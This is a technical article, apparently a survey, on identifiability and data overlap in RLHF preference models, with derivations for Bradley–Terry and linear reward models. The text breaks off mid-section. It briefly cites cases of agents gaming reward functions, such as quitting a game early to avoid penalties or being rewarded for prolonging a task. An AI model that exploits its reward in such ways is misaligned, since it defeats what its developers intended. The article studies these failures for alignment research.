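# Identifiability and overlap in human preference models beyond linear rewards

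## From pairwise choices to a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially large language models, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A statistical model converts many such choices into a reward function, which gives each prompt and response a number meant to represent how good the response is. Developers then train the system to produce responses with high rewards. Nobody observes the reward directly, so it has to be inferred from the choices, which may leave parts of it undetermined or allow only a rough estimate. How much can be inferred depends on which responses people compared and on what one assumes about how people choose.

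### Comparisons and labelers

Developers rely on choices partly because hand-written reward functions tend to produce unintended behavior. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. They date the modern approach to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring the objective from qualitative judgments. Choices also have advantages over model answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct response to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal one.

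A recorded choice of this kind is called a comparison, and the person who makes it is a labeler. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The labeler picks the second. The fit uses the prompt, the two answers and a record of which one won, but not the labeler's reason (such as accuracy, caution or length) or how close the choice was.

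*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers, then draw both responses in each comparison from that model. The comparisons therefore cover what the model wrote before preference training, while the reward function has to score what it writes afterwards.

### The link function and the Bradley–Terry model

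Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual models predict a probability of choice. They assume that this probability depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2 \mid x) = F\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The increasing function $F$ is the link function. It equals one half at zero, where the two responses are equally good. If $F$ is the logistic curve, the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

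$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward advantage of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being chosen. An advantage of 2 gives 88%, and an advantage of 5 gives more than 99%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits the formula to Zermelo, who used it for playing strengths in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. One way to motivate the formula is to suppose that the labeler perceives each reward with a random error and picks whichever response seems better. Errors from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, produce the logistic link, while normally distributed errors produce the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Few people have a view on which kind of error labelers make, and the logistic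 curve is popular largely because it is convenient.

### Fitting the reward, and using it

Developers fit the reward function by maximum likelihood, that is, they choose the function under which the recorded choices were most probable. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each comparison, they minimise

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose 100 labelers judge the same pair and 73 pick the first response. The likelihood is highest when the predicted probability of that choice is 0.73, which means a reward difference of $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. We can estimate the size of the difference only because the other 27 disagreed. If all 100 had agreed, the likelihood would keep rising as the difference grew, and no finite estimate would exist.

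That second case is close to ordinary practice, because many RLHF datasets hold only one label for each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, notes that fitting such labels without any other constraint could push the differences in reward towards infinity. The reward function itself provides a constraint. It is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number, and it tends to give similar texts similar rewards. A comparison of one pair therefore also affects the reward differences for pairs that no labeler has seen.

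The fitted reward then has a few uses. The best known is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy (the system regarded as a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses) to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes departure from the fine-tuned starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with weight $\beta$. Developers can instead leave the policy unchanged, sample $N$ responses and return the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-$N$. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It still assumes a reward and the Bradley–Terry model, so the same questions arise about what the comparisons determine.

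### What unlimited data would determine

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, up to stated harmless changes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) define identifiability similarly for rewards, requiring that an infinite and exhaustive set of preferences be enough to infer a reward function equivalent in behaviour to the true one. The definition does not depend on sample size or the choice of algorithm. If a quantity is not identifiable, collecting more of the same data will never determine it.

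Some ambiguity is always there. Take any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone and add it to the reward of every response to that prompt. Then

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+f(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+f(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so every choice probability stays as it was, whatever the link function. Two reward functions that differ in this way fit any dataset equally well. Only differences between responses to the same prompt can be learned.

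Adding $f(x)$ to the reward does not change the optimal policy. Under the penalised objective, that policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding $f(x)$ multiplies this expression by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response, and the common factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Rafailov and colleagues state as lemmas that the shift changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. Best-of-$N$ selection is also unaffected, since adding the same constant to every response's reward does not change which response ranks first.

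Whether a change to the reward is harmless depends on how the reward is used, though. If labelers compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the reward scores can't show whether a system's poems are better than its code. For agents that act over many steps, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a theorem that the choice probabilities for all pairs of state sequences determine the total reward of each sequence up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. Comparisons of short clips of behaviour can be less informative. Adding 1 to the reward of every step changes no choice between clips of equal length, but it rewards an agent for prolonging the task. Knox and colleagues prove that the standard model can fail to identify an equivalent reward when trajectories of different lengths are possible.

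Unlike the constant, the scale of the reward is fixed by a known link function, because doubling every reward changes the choice probabilities, for example from 73% to 88%. This works only because labelers are noisy. If they always picked the response with the higher reward, the data would reveal the order of the responses but not how far apart their rewards are.

### The comparison graph

Which score differences the data determine depends on which responses were compared. The comparison graph has a node for each response and an edge between any two that labelers compared. Fang and colleagues define identifiability relative to this graph. They report that, for a list of items that each have their own free score, a connected graph suffices once one fixes the additive constant, for example by making the scores sum to zero. A and C need not be compared directly if both have been compared with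 B. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data can then rank two items from different pieces.

RLHF data seem to fall far short of this standard, because labelers compare only responses to the same prompt, so the graph has at least as many pieces as there are prompts. Having one piece per prompt is harmless, since it leaves only $f(x)$ undetermined. But suppose labelers compared four answers to one prompt only as A against B and C against D. That prompt would then have two free constants, and the choices would give no evidence on whether A is better than C, which the policy depends on.

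Reward learning remains possible if we assume that one reward function scores all responses through features they share. This assumption about the form of the reward takes the place of the graph edges that make players' scores comparable in a tournament. If A and C differ in length and politeness, other comparisons involving length and politeness provide evidence about their relative reward. Assumptions of this sort can give strong guarantees. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, given enough comparisons of texts represented as numerical vectors, the estimate converges to the true reward up to an additive constant.

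### Short answers, long answers, and three ways to fail

Suppose every comparison is between answers of 20 to 60 words, but the trained system writes answers of 500 words. The labelers' choices may be excellent evidence about short answers but weak evidence about the ones users will get. In this case, overlap is poor. Overlap, which statisticians also call coverage or positivity, is the degree to which the collected comparisons provide evidence about the responses we want to evaluate.

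The example is plausible because training itself makes the two sets of responses diverge. Liu and colleagues warn that an optimised policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, and they list excessive length as a typical symptom. One purpose of the penalty in the training objective is to limit this by keeping the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

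Let the reward be linear in length, with one unknown coefficient (and ignore everything else about the answers). Three different things can go wrong.

If the two answers in every pair have the same length, length never contributes to a difference in reward, so any value of its coefficient fits the choices equally well. This is a failure of identifiability, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would not fix it.

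If lengths within a pair do vary between 20 and 60 words, the coefficient is identifiable, but overlap may still fail in the sense that the estimate is too imprecise for its purpose. An error of 0.01 per word adds up to 0.4 across the 40 words that separate the shortest answer from the longest, enough to predict 60% when the true probability is 50%. Between a 20-word and a 500-word answer, the same error per word adds up to 4.8, and a true 50% becomes a predicted 99%. More data of the same kind would help slowly, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Bringing the second error down to the size of the first would take about 144 times as many comparisons. A modest number of comparisons that include long answers would help far more.

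Suppose instead that labelers like extra words up to about 100 and dislike them after that. If the data contain only short answers, a straight line fits them perfectly, and unlimited data of this kind would yield a precise coefficient but badly wrong predictions for 500-word answers. This is misspecification, meaning that the assumed model of choice is false, here in the part that describes the reward. A reward function flexible enough to bend at 100 words would avoid the mistake, but the short answers could not determine where or how it bends, so the reward would not be identifiable. Whether the problem is misspecification or non-identifiability therefore depends on the assumptions as much as on the data. A strong assumption can make a reward identifiable on paper by ruling out, without evidence, alternatives that the data cannot exclude.

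Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the kind of failure that comes from imprecise estimates. They took responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, set the true reward to one quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second, and computed the choices from that reward. They then built training sets that varied in how strongly the two qualities were correlated. On new examples with the same correlation as in training, accuracy fell only from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% at a correlation of 0.9. On examples where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where chance is 50%. No combination of the two qualities was strictly missing from the training data, so unlimited data would have separated them, and the paper treats the drop as a statistical problem rather than a loss of identifiability.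 Testing only on held-out comparisons with the training correlation would have hidden most of this drop. The setting was not extreme, since the two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset.

Knox and colleagues give an example of misspecification in the model of how people choose. The usual model for agents assumes that labelers prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the larger sum, because the scrape incurs a penalty and the crash comes after the clip ends, but most people would presumably prefer the second. In a grid-world task with human labelers, a model based on regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, predicted choices better than a model based on the sum of rewards.

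### What the standard linear analysis assumes

In the linear reward model, the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The information matrix alone shows which weights the comparisons determine and how precisely. This analysis assumes the following.

1. **The link function is known.** It is usually the logistic curve, and it supplies the scale of the reward.
2. **The reward is linear in known features.** For a language model these might be the 4,096 numbers by which a network such as LLaMA 7B represents a prompt and response. In practice developers often train the whole network, so the features move during the fit.
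3. **Choices depend on reward alone.** The difference in reward fixes the probability, whichever response appears on the left, whatever the labeler happens to notice, and whether or not the preferences run in a circle as in rock–paper–scissors.
4. **The records are complete.** Nothing missing from the data affects the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the counterexample of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like technical answers, in a dataset that does not record who is an expert.
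5. **Preferences are stable.** The same reward function generated the first comparison and the last.
6. **Labelers are honest.** Each reports a preference and does not choose for effect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling the choices of people who disagree can itself create a motive to report strategically.

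## Why linear reward models are tractable

Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the list of $d$ known features that describe a prompt $x$ and response $y$. The linear reward model is then

$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y) = \theta_1\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \theta_d\,\phi_d(x,y).$$

Only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. The features can be any functions of the text, so the reward can still be nonlinear in a quantity such as length. For the labelers who start to dislike extra words at about 100, a model can use two features, the length and the number of words beyond 100. Its reward can then rise with length up to 100 words and fall after that, while the model remains linear in its weights.

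### The likelihood in difference vectors

For comparison $i$, subtract the features of the second response from those of the first:

$$z_i = \phi(x_i,y_{i1}) - \phi(x_i,y_{i2}).$$

This is the difference vector. The reward difference is $\theta^\top z_i$, so under the Bradley–Terry model the labeler picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the labeler picked the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of $n$ comparisons is

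$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[a_i\log\sigma(\theta^\top z_i) + (1-a_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big)\Big].$$

As Liu and colleagues point out, this is a logistic regression on feature differences, so a well-understood statistical method applies directly.

The logistic curve has slope $\sigma'(t)=\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$. Differentiating once and then again gives

$$\nabla\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \big(a_i-\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big)z_i, \qquad \nabla^2\ell(\theta) = -\sum_i \sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)\,z_i z_i^\top.$$

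For any direction $v$, the second derivative of the log-likelihood along $v$ is $-\sum_i\sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)(v^\top z_i)^2$. Every term in the sum is nonnegative, so the second derivative is never positive and the log-likelihood is concave. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum, so a local ascent algorithm cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

The recorded choices $a_i$ have dropped out of the second derivative. The curvature depends on which pairs the labelers saw and on $\theta$, but not on who won. Reversing its sign and averaging gives the information matrix:

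$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)\,z_i z_i^\top.$$

Each comparison contributes the outer product of its difference vector with itself, a $d\times d$ table of products of feature differences, weighted by the slope of the logistic curve. The slope is 0.25 when the two responses are equally good, 0.105 when the better one wins 88% of the time, and about 0.007 at a reward difference of 5. A nearly certain outcome therefore carries little information. About 38 comparisons at a reward difference of 5 provide as much information as one comparison between equally good responses with the same difference vector.

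### Which weights the choices determine

Suppose two weight vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$ give the same choice probability for every compared pair. The logistic curve is strictly increasing, so $\theta^\top z=\theta'^\top z$ for every difference vector $z$, and $v=\theta-\theta'$ is orthogonal to all of them. Conversely, adding any such $v$ to the weights changes no probability. The weights are therefore identifiable exactly when only the zero vector is orthogonal to every difference vector, that is, when the difference vectors span the feature space.

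One can check this with a matrix that contains no unknowns:

$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top.$$

Since $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the average of $(v^\top z_i)^2$, it is zero only when $v$ is orthogonal to every difference vector. The null space of $\Sigma$ is the set of all such $v$, which are the changes to the weights that no amount of this data can detect. The information matrix has the same null space because the slope is always positive.

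A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses in a pair, so its weight always lies in the null space of $\Sigma$. This is the linear form of the harmless shift $f(x)$. If the features are one indicator per response, then $\Sigma$ is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) remark in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. The null space of $\Sigma$ then contains one free constant for each connected component of the graph, so the span condition includes the connectivity condition for tournaments as a special case.

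The null space of $\Sigma$ can also reveal missing data, but only for features that are in the model. Suppose labelers dislike answers over 100 words, but no answer in the data exceeds 60. If the model includes the feature "words beyond 100", that feature is zero in every comparison, and $\Sigma$ shows that its weight is undetermined. If length is the model's only feature, $\Sigma$ shows no gap.

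A reward difference can be identifiable even when some weights are not. Let $c$ be the difference in features between two responses we want to compare, so that the reward difference is $c^\top\theta$. Adding a null vector $v$ to the weights changes the reward difference by $c^\top v$. The reward difference is therefore identifiable exactly when $c^\top v = 0$ for every null vector $v$, which is equivalent to $c$ lying in the span of the difference vectors.

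### Overlap as a length

Identifiability is a yes-or-no matter, whereas overlap comes in degrees. When the weights are identifiable and $n$ is large, $\hat\theta$ is approximately normal around the true weights, with covariance $\mathcal{I}(\theta)^{-1}/n$. The standard error of an estimated reward difference $c^\top\hat\theta$ is then

$$\frac{\|c\|_{\mathcal{I}^{-1}}}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \|c\|_{\mathcal{I}^{-1}} = \sqrt{c^\top\mathcal{I}(\theta)^{-1}c}.$$

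The length $\|c\|_{\mathcal{I}^{-1}}$ of a target direction $c$ measures linear overlap. A shorter length means better overlap, because the comparisons provide more information about $c$. If $c$ is outside the span of the difference vectors, we set its length to infinity.

This length explains the earlier example of short and long answers. When word count is the only feature, the length is twelve times as great for two answers that differ by 480 words as for two that differ by 40.

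Replacing $\mathcal{I}$ by $\Sigma$ gives a version with another useful meaning. For any error $e$ in the weights, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|c^\top e| \le \|c\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|e\|_{\Sigma}, \qquad \|e\|_\Sigma^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (e^\top z_i)^2.$$

Here $\|e\|_\Sigma$ is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of the collected pairs. Some error vector attains equality, so $\|c\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is the largest possible ratio of error on the target to error on the data. The connectivity degree, which measures overlap for general reward functions, uses the reciprocal of a similar ratio.

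### Two examples with two features

Suppose labelers make 10,000 comparisons. In 9,900 of them the responses differ by one unit in feature A and agree in B. In the other 100 they differ by one unit in B and agree in A. If both weights are near zero, the slope is close to 1/4 throughout, and

$$n\,\mathcal{I} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 9900/4 & 0\\ 0 & 100/4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2475&0\\0&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

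The standard errors are $1/\sqrt{2475}\approx 0.02$ for A and $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$ for B. Both weights are identifiable, but B's is estimated ten times less precisely. For two equally good responses one unit apart in B, a 95% interval for the choice probability runs from about 40% to 60%, compared with 49% to 51% for one unit of A. Held-out comparisons drawn from the same mixture would hardly reveal this difference in precision, since 99% of them do not involve B.

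Either 10,000 more comparisons in the same proportions or 100 more chosen to differ in B would reduce the standard error for B to 0.14.

Now suppose that in every comparison the first response exceeds the second by one unit in A and by one unit in B. Every difference vector is $(1,1)$, and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The null space consists of multiples of $(1,-1)$, so the choices determine only $\theta_A+\theta_B$. Weights of $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-3,5)$ therefore fit equally well. With 10,000 comparisons and a sum near zero, the standard error of the sum is 0.02, but the choices still don't determine whether a response that is better only in A has a higher or lower reward.

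If 100 of these comparisons differ only in A, both weights become identifiable. The standard error of their sum stays at about 0.02, but the standard error of each weight is about 0.2. This explains the drop in accuracy that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured.

The second example also shows that a normalisation has to suit the data. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero to make them identifiable. That rule removes the free constant when features are indicators of responses in a connected graph. Here it would set to zero the one quantity that the data determine and leave the undetermined direction $(1,-1)$ free.

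### One matrix for all weights

The information matrix depends on the weights we are trying to estimate, which is awkward for a guarantee. Bounded rewards remove the difficulty. If feature vectors have length at most $L$ and the weight vector has length at most $B$, no reward difference exceeds $2LB$ in size. The slope of the logistic curve then stays between 1/4 and

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

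For every permitted $\theta$ it follows that

$$\gamma\,\Sigma \preceq \mathcal{I}(\theta) \preceq \tfrac14\Sigma,$$

where $\preceq$ means that the matrix on the left gives no direction more information than the matrix on the right. One matrix, computable from the features alone, therefore controls the curvature at the true weights, at the estimate and everywhere between them.

In a linear model, $\theta$ affects the weight on each outer product $z_i z_i^\top$ but not the vectors $z_i$, so a dataset is informative about the same directions at every $\theta$. In a nonlinear model, the gradient of the reward difference replaces $z_i$ and depends on the parameters, so a dataset can be informative about a direction at one parameter value and uninformative about it at another.

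Bounding the rewards may control the slope only loosely, however. If rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, the slope varies by a factor of 2.4. If they lie between $-5$ and $5$, it can vary by a factor of about 5,500.

### The error bound

Zhu and colleagues turn this argument into a bound for finite samples. Let $\Sigma_\lambda$ be $\Sigma$ with a small number $\lambda>0$ added to each diagonal entry, so that it always has an inverse. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum likelihood estimate satisfies

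$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_\lambda} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},$$

where $\theta^\star$ is the true weight vector and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem. (The lemma prints $\gamma$ with $LB$ in the exponents. Its proof has $2LB$, which is what the assumptions support.)

The proof combines the curvature of the loss with the noise in the choices. Moving by $e$ from the true weights changes the average loss by at least $\gamma\|e\|_\Sigma^2$ plus a term linear in $e$. The estimate fits the data at least as well as the true weights do, so the linear term must offset the quadratic one. The size of the linear term depends on the gradient at the true weights. This gradient is an average of independent terms, each a difference vector multiplied by the gap between a choice and its probability. Its squared length, measured with $\Sigma^{-1}$,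 is of order $d/n$. Dividing the gradient's length by $\gamma$ gives the bound.

If $\Sigma$ is invertible, we can set $\lambda=0$. Otherwise, $\lambda$ keeps the formula finite without adding information. With the value that Zhu and colleagues suggest, the bound for a null direction limits the error to a constant times $B$, and we had already assumed a limit of that kind.

The analysis extends to labelers who rank $K$ responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs and fitted them as if they were separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method converges, although using the likelihood of the whole ranking is more efficient in large samples.

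### Pessimistic estimation

The bound covers errors on response pairs like those collected. A policy may choose very different responses, and Zhu and colleagues construct a small case in which this makes the policy perform badly. Their example has one prompt, four responses and two relevant features, with true weights $-1$ and $0.1$.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
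| $y_2$ | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| $y_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $y_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Labelers compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ in all but one of $n$ comparisons, which gives a precise estimate of the second weight. The remaining comparison is between $y_2$ and $y_3$ and is the only evidence about the first weight. With probability of about 27%, the labeler prefers $y_2$, the worse response. The estimated first weight is then positive, and the policy that maximises estimated reward picks $y_1$ or $y_2$, at a loss of about 1. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes, but the error measured by $\Sigma$ goes to zero because one comparison in $n$ hardly affects the average.

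The remedy is to judge each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. Let $f$ stand for the right-hand side of the error bound and $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the average features of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives. The pessimistic value is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v) - f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}},$$

where $v$ is a fixed reference vector. The penalty is the linear overlap of the policy's features relative to $v$, multiplied by the size of the estimation error. Choosing the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest pessimistic value guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that

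$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) \le 2f\,\|\bar\phi_{\pi^\star}-v\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}},$$

where $J$ is the true expected reward and $\pi^\star$ the best policy.

Only the best policy's overlap appears on the right-hand side. When the true weights lie in the confidence set, the rule never overestimates a policy's value, so it cannot choose a bad, poorly covered policy because of an overestimate. The only possible error is to underestimate the best policy's value, and that policy's overlap limits the size of the underestimate. Zhu and colleagues also show that, up to constants, no other method does better in the worst case over problems with the same bound on this length. In their simulations of the four-response case, with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank with more data, while the ordinary policy continued to perform poorly.

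The reference vector $v$ is needed because comparisons determine only differences. Suppose a prompt has two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Every difference vector is $(0,1)$ or its negative, so comparisons cannot determine the first weight, although it doesn't affect which response is better. With $v=0$, the response $(1,1)$ has a component in the null direction, so its penalty grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $v=(1,0)$, subtracting $v$ removes that component, and the length is at most 1.

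Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the most common feature vector in the data as $v$, but this rule can fail in their own four-response case. The pessimistic policy succeeds there with $v=(0,0)$, the features of $y_3$, because $y_4$ differs from $y_3$ only in the well-covered second feature. The most common response, however, is $y_2$. Both $y_3$ and $y_4$ differ from $y_2$ in the poorly covered first feature, while $y_1$ does not, so the pessimistic policy would pick $y_1$ or $y_2$ and lose about as much as the ordinary one. The theorem still holds, but its right-hand side no longer shrinks. A good reference vector is one that the data connect to the best policy, and nobody knows in advance which vector that is.

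Current reward models approximate the same idea without an exact matrix. *RewardUQ* (2026) studies models that output a lower and an upper bound for each reward. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains an ensemble of small networks on the last-token features of a frozen language model. It gets a lower bound by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of the networks' predictions from their mean. Zhu and colleagues observe that the penalty for departing from the starting model can also act as crude pessimism.

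### Using the matrix to choose pairs

Computing $\Sigma$ requires features but no labels, so developers can evaluate a set of comparisons before paying anyone to label them. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) gives this as a reason to design questions around the matrix of difference vectors rather than criteria based on the Fisher information, which require an estimate of the unknown parameters.

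There are several ways to turn a matrix into a single score. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant, an E-optimal design maximises the smallest eigenvalue, which corresponds to the direction with the least information, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest value of $\|z\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ over possible difference vectors. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem that D-optimal and G-optimal designs coincide. It can therefore control the worst prediction by maximising a determinant, which is easier to compute. In the example with separate A and B comparisons, an even split is optimal under all three criteria. It reduces the largest squared length from 100 to 2 and makes both standard errors 0.028.

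Leaving out the weights can overstate how informative a comparison is. Liu and colleagues note that a comparison is informative when its feature difference is large and its outcome is not close to certain, and these conditions can conflict. For a single feature with weight $w$ and difference $t$, the information is $t^2\sigma'(wt)$. It peaks at $wt\approx 2.4$, where the better response wins about 92% of the time. Beyond that point, a larger difference provides less information but still adds more to $\Sigma$.

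Adaptive methods can use labelers' earlier answers to choose the next comparison. Zhu and colleagues propose choosing the pair with the largest $\|z\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}$, which past comparisons cover worst. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also includes the slopes. It fits a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model and estimates its uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, which uses the inverse of the curvature at the fitted weights as their covariance. The same tools suit learning a single user's reward, because one user will not answer thousands of questions. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) applies them to a user's choices among several options at a time.

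Precise weights are only a means to a good policy, and some weights matter more to it than others. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion that takes this into account. They start from the observation that generating responses costs little compared with labeling them. Developers could therefore generate a large pool and send labelers only the most useful pairs. For direct preference optimization, they prove that the loss in the penalised objective is at most a constant times

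$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(V\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big).$$

In the linear case, $V$ is the covariance of the optimal policy's response features for a given prompt, averaged over prompts. The pseudoinverse $\Sigma^\dagger$ inverts $\Sigma$ on the identifiable directions and is zero on the null space. The trace is the average squared distance, measured by $\Sigma^\dagger$, between the features of a response from the optimal policy and that policy's mean features for the same prompt. This is again linear overlap, averaged over the responses that the final system should produce. A matching lower bound of the same form applies to every estimator, averaged over a prior on the weights.

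The loss here falls as $1/n$, whereas the pessimistic bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$. The penalised objective is flat at its maximum, so a small error in the weights lowers the objective only in proportion to the square of the error. This does not hold for a policy that always takes the top-scoring response.

Since $V$ depends on the unknown optimal policy, Han and colleagues substitute the starting model and prove that the resulting design is within a constant factor of the best one. The factor depends on how far the starting model is from the optimal policy. In simulations with known rewards, this design performed nearly as well as the ideal one, and picking pairs uniformly was less efficient. Sampling responses in proportion to their probability under the starting model, much as the standard procedure does, did poorly, and in the simplest setting it hardly improved with more labels. When the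 model's probability is concentrated on a few responses, sampling keeps returning them, and comparing near-duplicates yields short difference vectors.

The tests on language models are more modest. Using GPT-2-large and film reviews, Han and colleagues chose 175 comparisons from a pool of 1,000 prompts in one test, and the best pair among eight responses to each of 175 prompts in another. Both selections gave higher reward than arbitrary ones for the same departure from the starting model. They also tested a model of 2.8 billion parameters on 160,800 dialogue comparisons from Anthropic. Selecting 50% or 60% of the pool by their criterion gave higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4.1, than an arbitrary subset of equal size. Because the tests compared the criterion only with arbitrary selection, they support choosing comparisons by design but do not show that this criterion is better than others.

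### When a linear head justifies the model

A reward model can use a language model's internal state at the end of the text as its features. A linear head can then compute the reward as a weighted sum of those features. If developers freeze the rest of the network and train only this head, the linear analysis applies to the fit exactly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* freezes its features but uses nonlinear heads, so it does not fully meet this condition.

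Freezing the features makes the fit linear, but the true reward is linear in them only if they contain whatever labelers respond to, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Pretraining gives some reason to expect this, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong reward models for image captions from a linear head on frozen features. The qualities the head picked up depended on the layer that supplied the features and on the training comparisons. Higher accuracy on preference benchmarks did not always mean better best-of-$N$ selection. Retraining on the policy's own verified outputs improved caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy, as one would expect if overlap with the policy's responses matters more than overlap with the benchmark.

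The difference vectors must also span the feature space, or at least the part of it that the policy will use. Liu and colleagues list feature dimensions from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. Ten thousand comparisons can span at most 10,000 dimensions, so with GPT-3's features the weights would remain undetermined in at least 2,288 directions. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, argue that high-dimensional data rarely meet the coverage conditions for recovering the weights.

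Li and colleagues also argue that recovering every weight is unnecessary, because real feature vectors tend to lie near a much smaller subspace. They prove that if the part of any feature vector outside the covered subspace shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the policy's loss falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, with no explicit dependence on the number of features. However, they assume that the learner observes true rewards. Comparisons provide less information, since they cover only the subspace of feature differences. The assumption that the uncovered part shrinks is also an overlap assumption, and it must be checked for the responses that the trained system will write.

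When developers train the whole network instead, the features change, so a matrix computed from the initial features may not describe the final model. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to construct valid confidence bounds when the features change slowly. Their extension to nonlinear rewards also has an error term that more data does not remove.

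## Unknown links between reward and choice

Replacing the logistic curve with another known link doesn't change which weights can be identified, as long as the link never goes flat, but it can greatly change how precisely they are estimated. If the link is unknown, we have to infer both its shape and the reward from the choices.

### Known links that are not logistic

In a generalized linear model, the labeler picks the first response with probability $F(\theta^\top z)$, where $F$ is a known increasing function. If $F$ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities still imply equal values of $\theta^\top z$, so the span condition survives. The information matrix becomes

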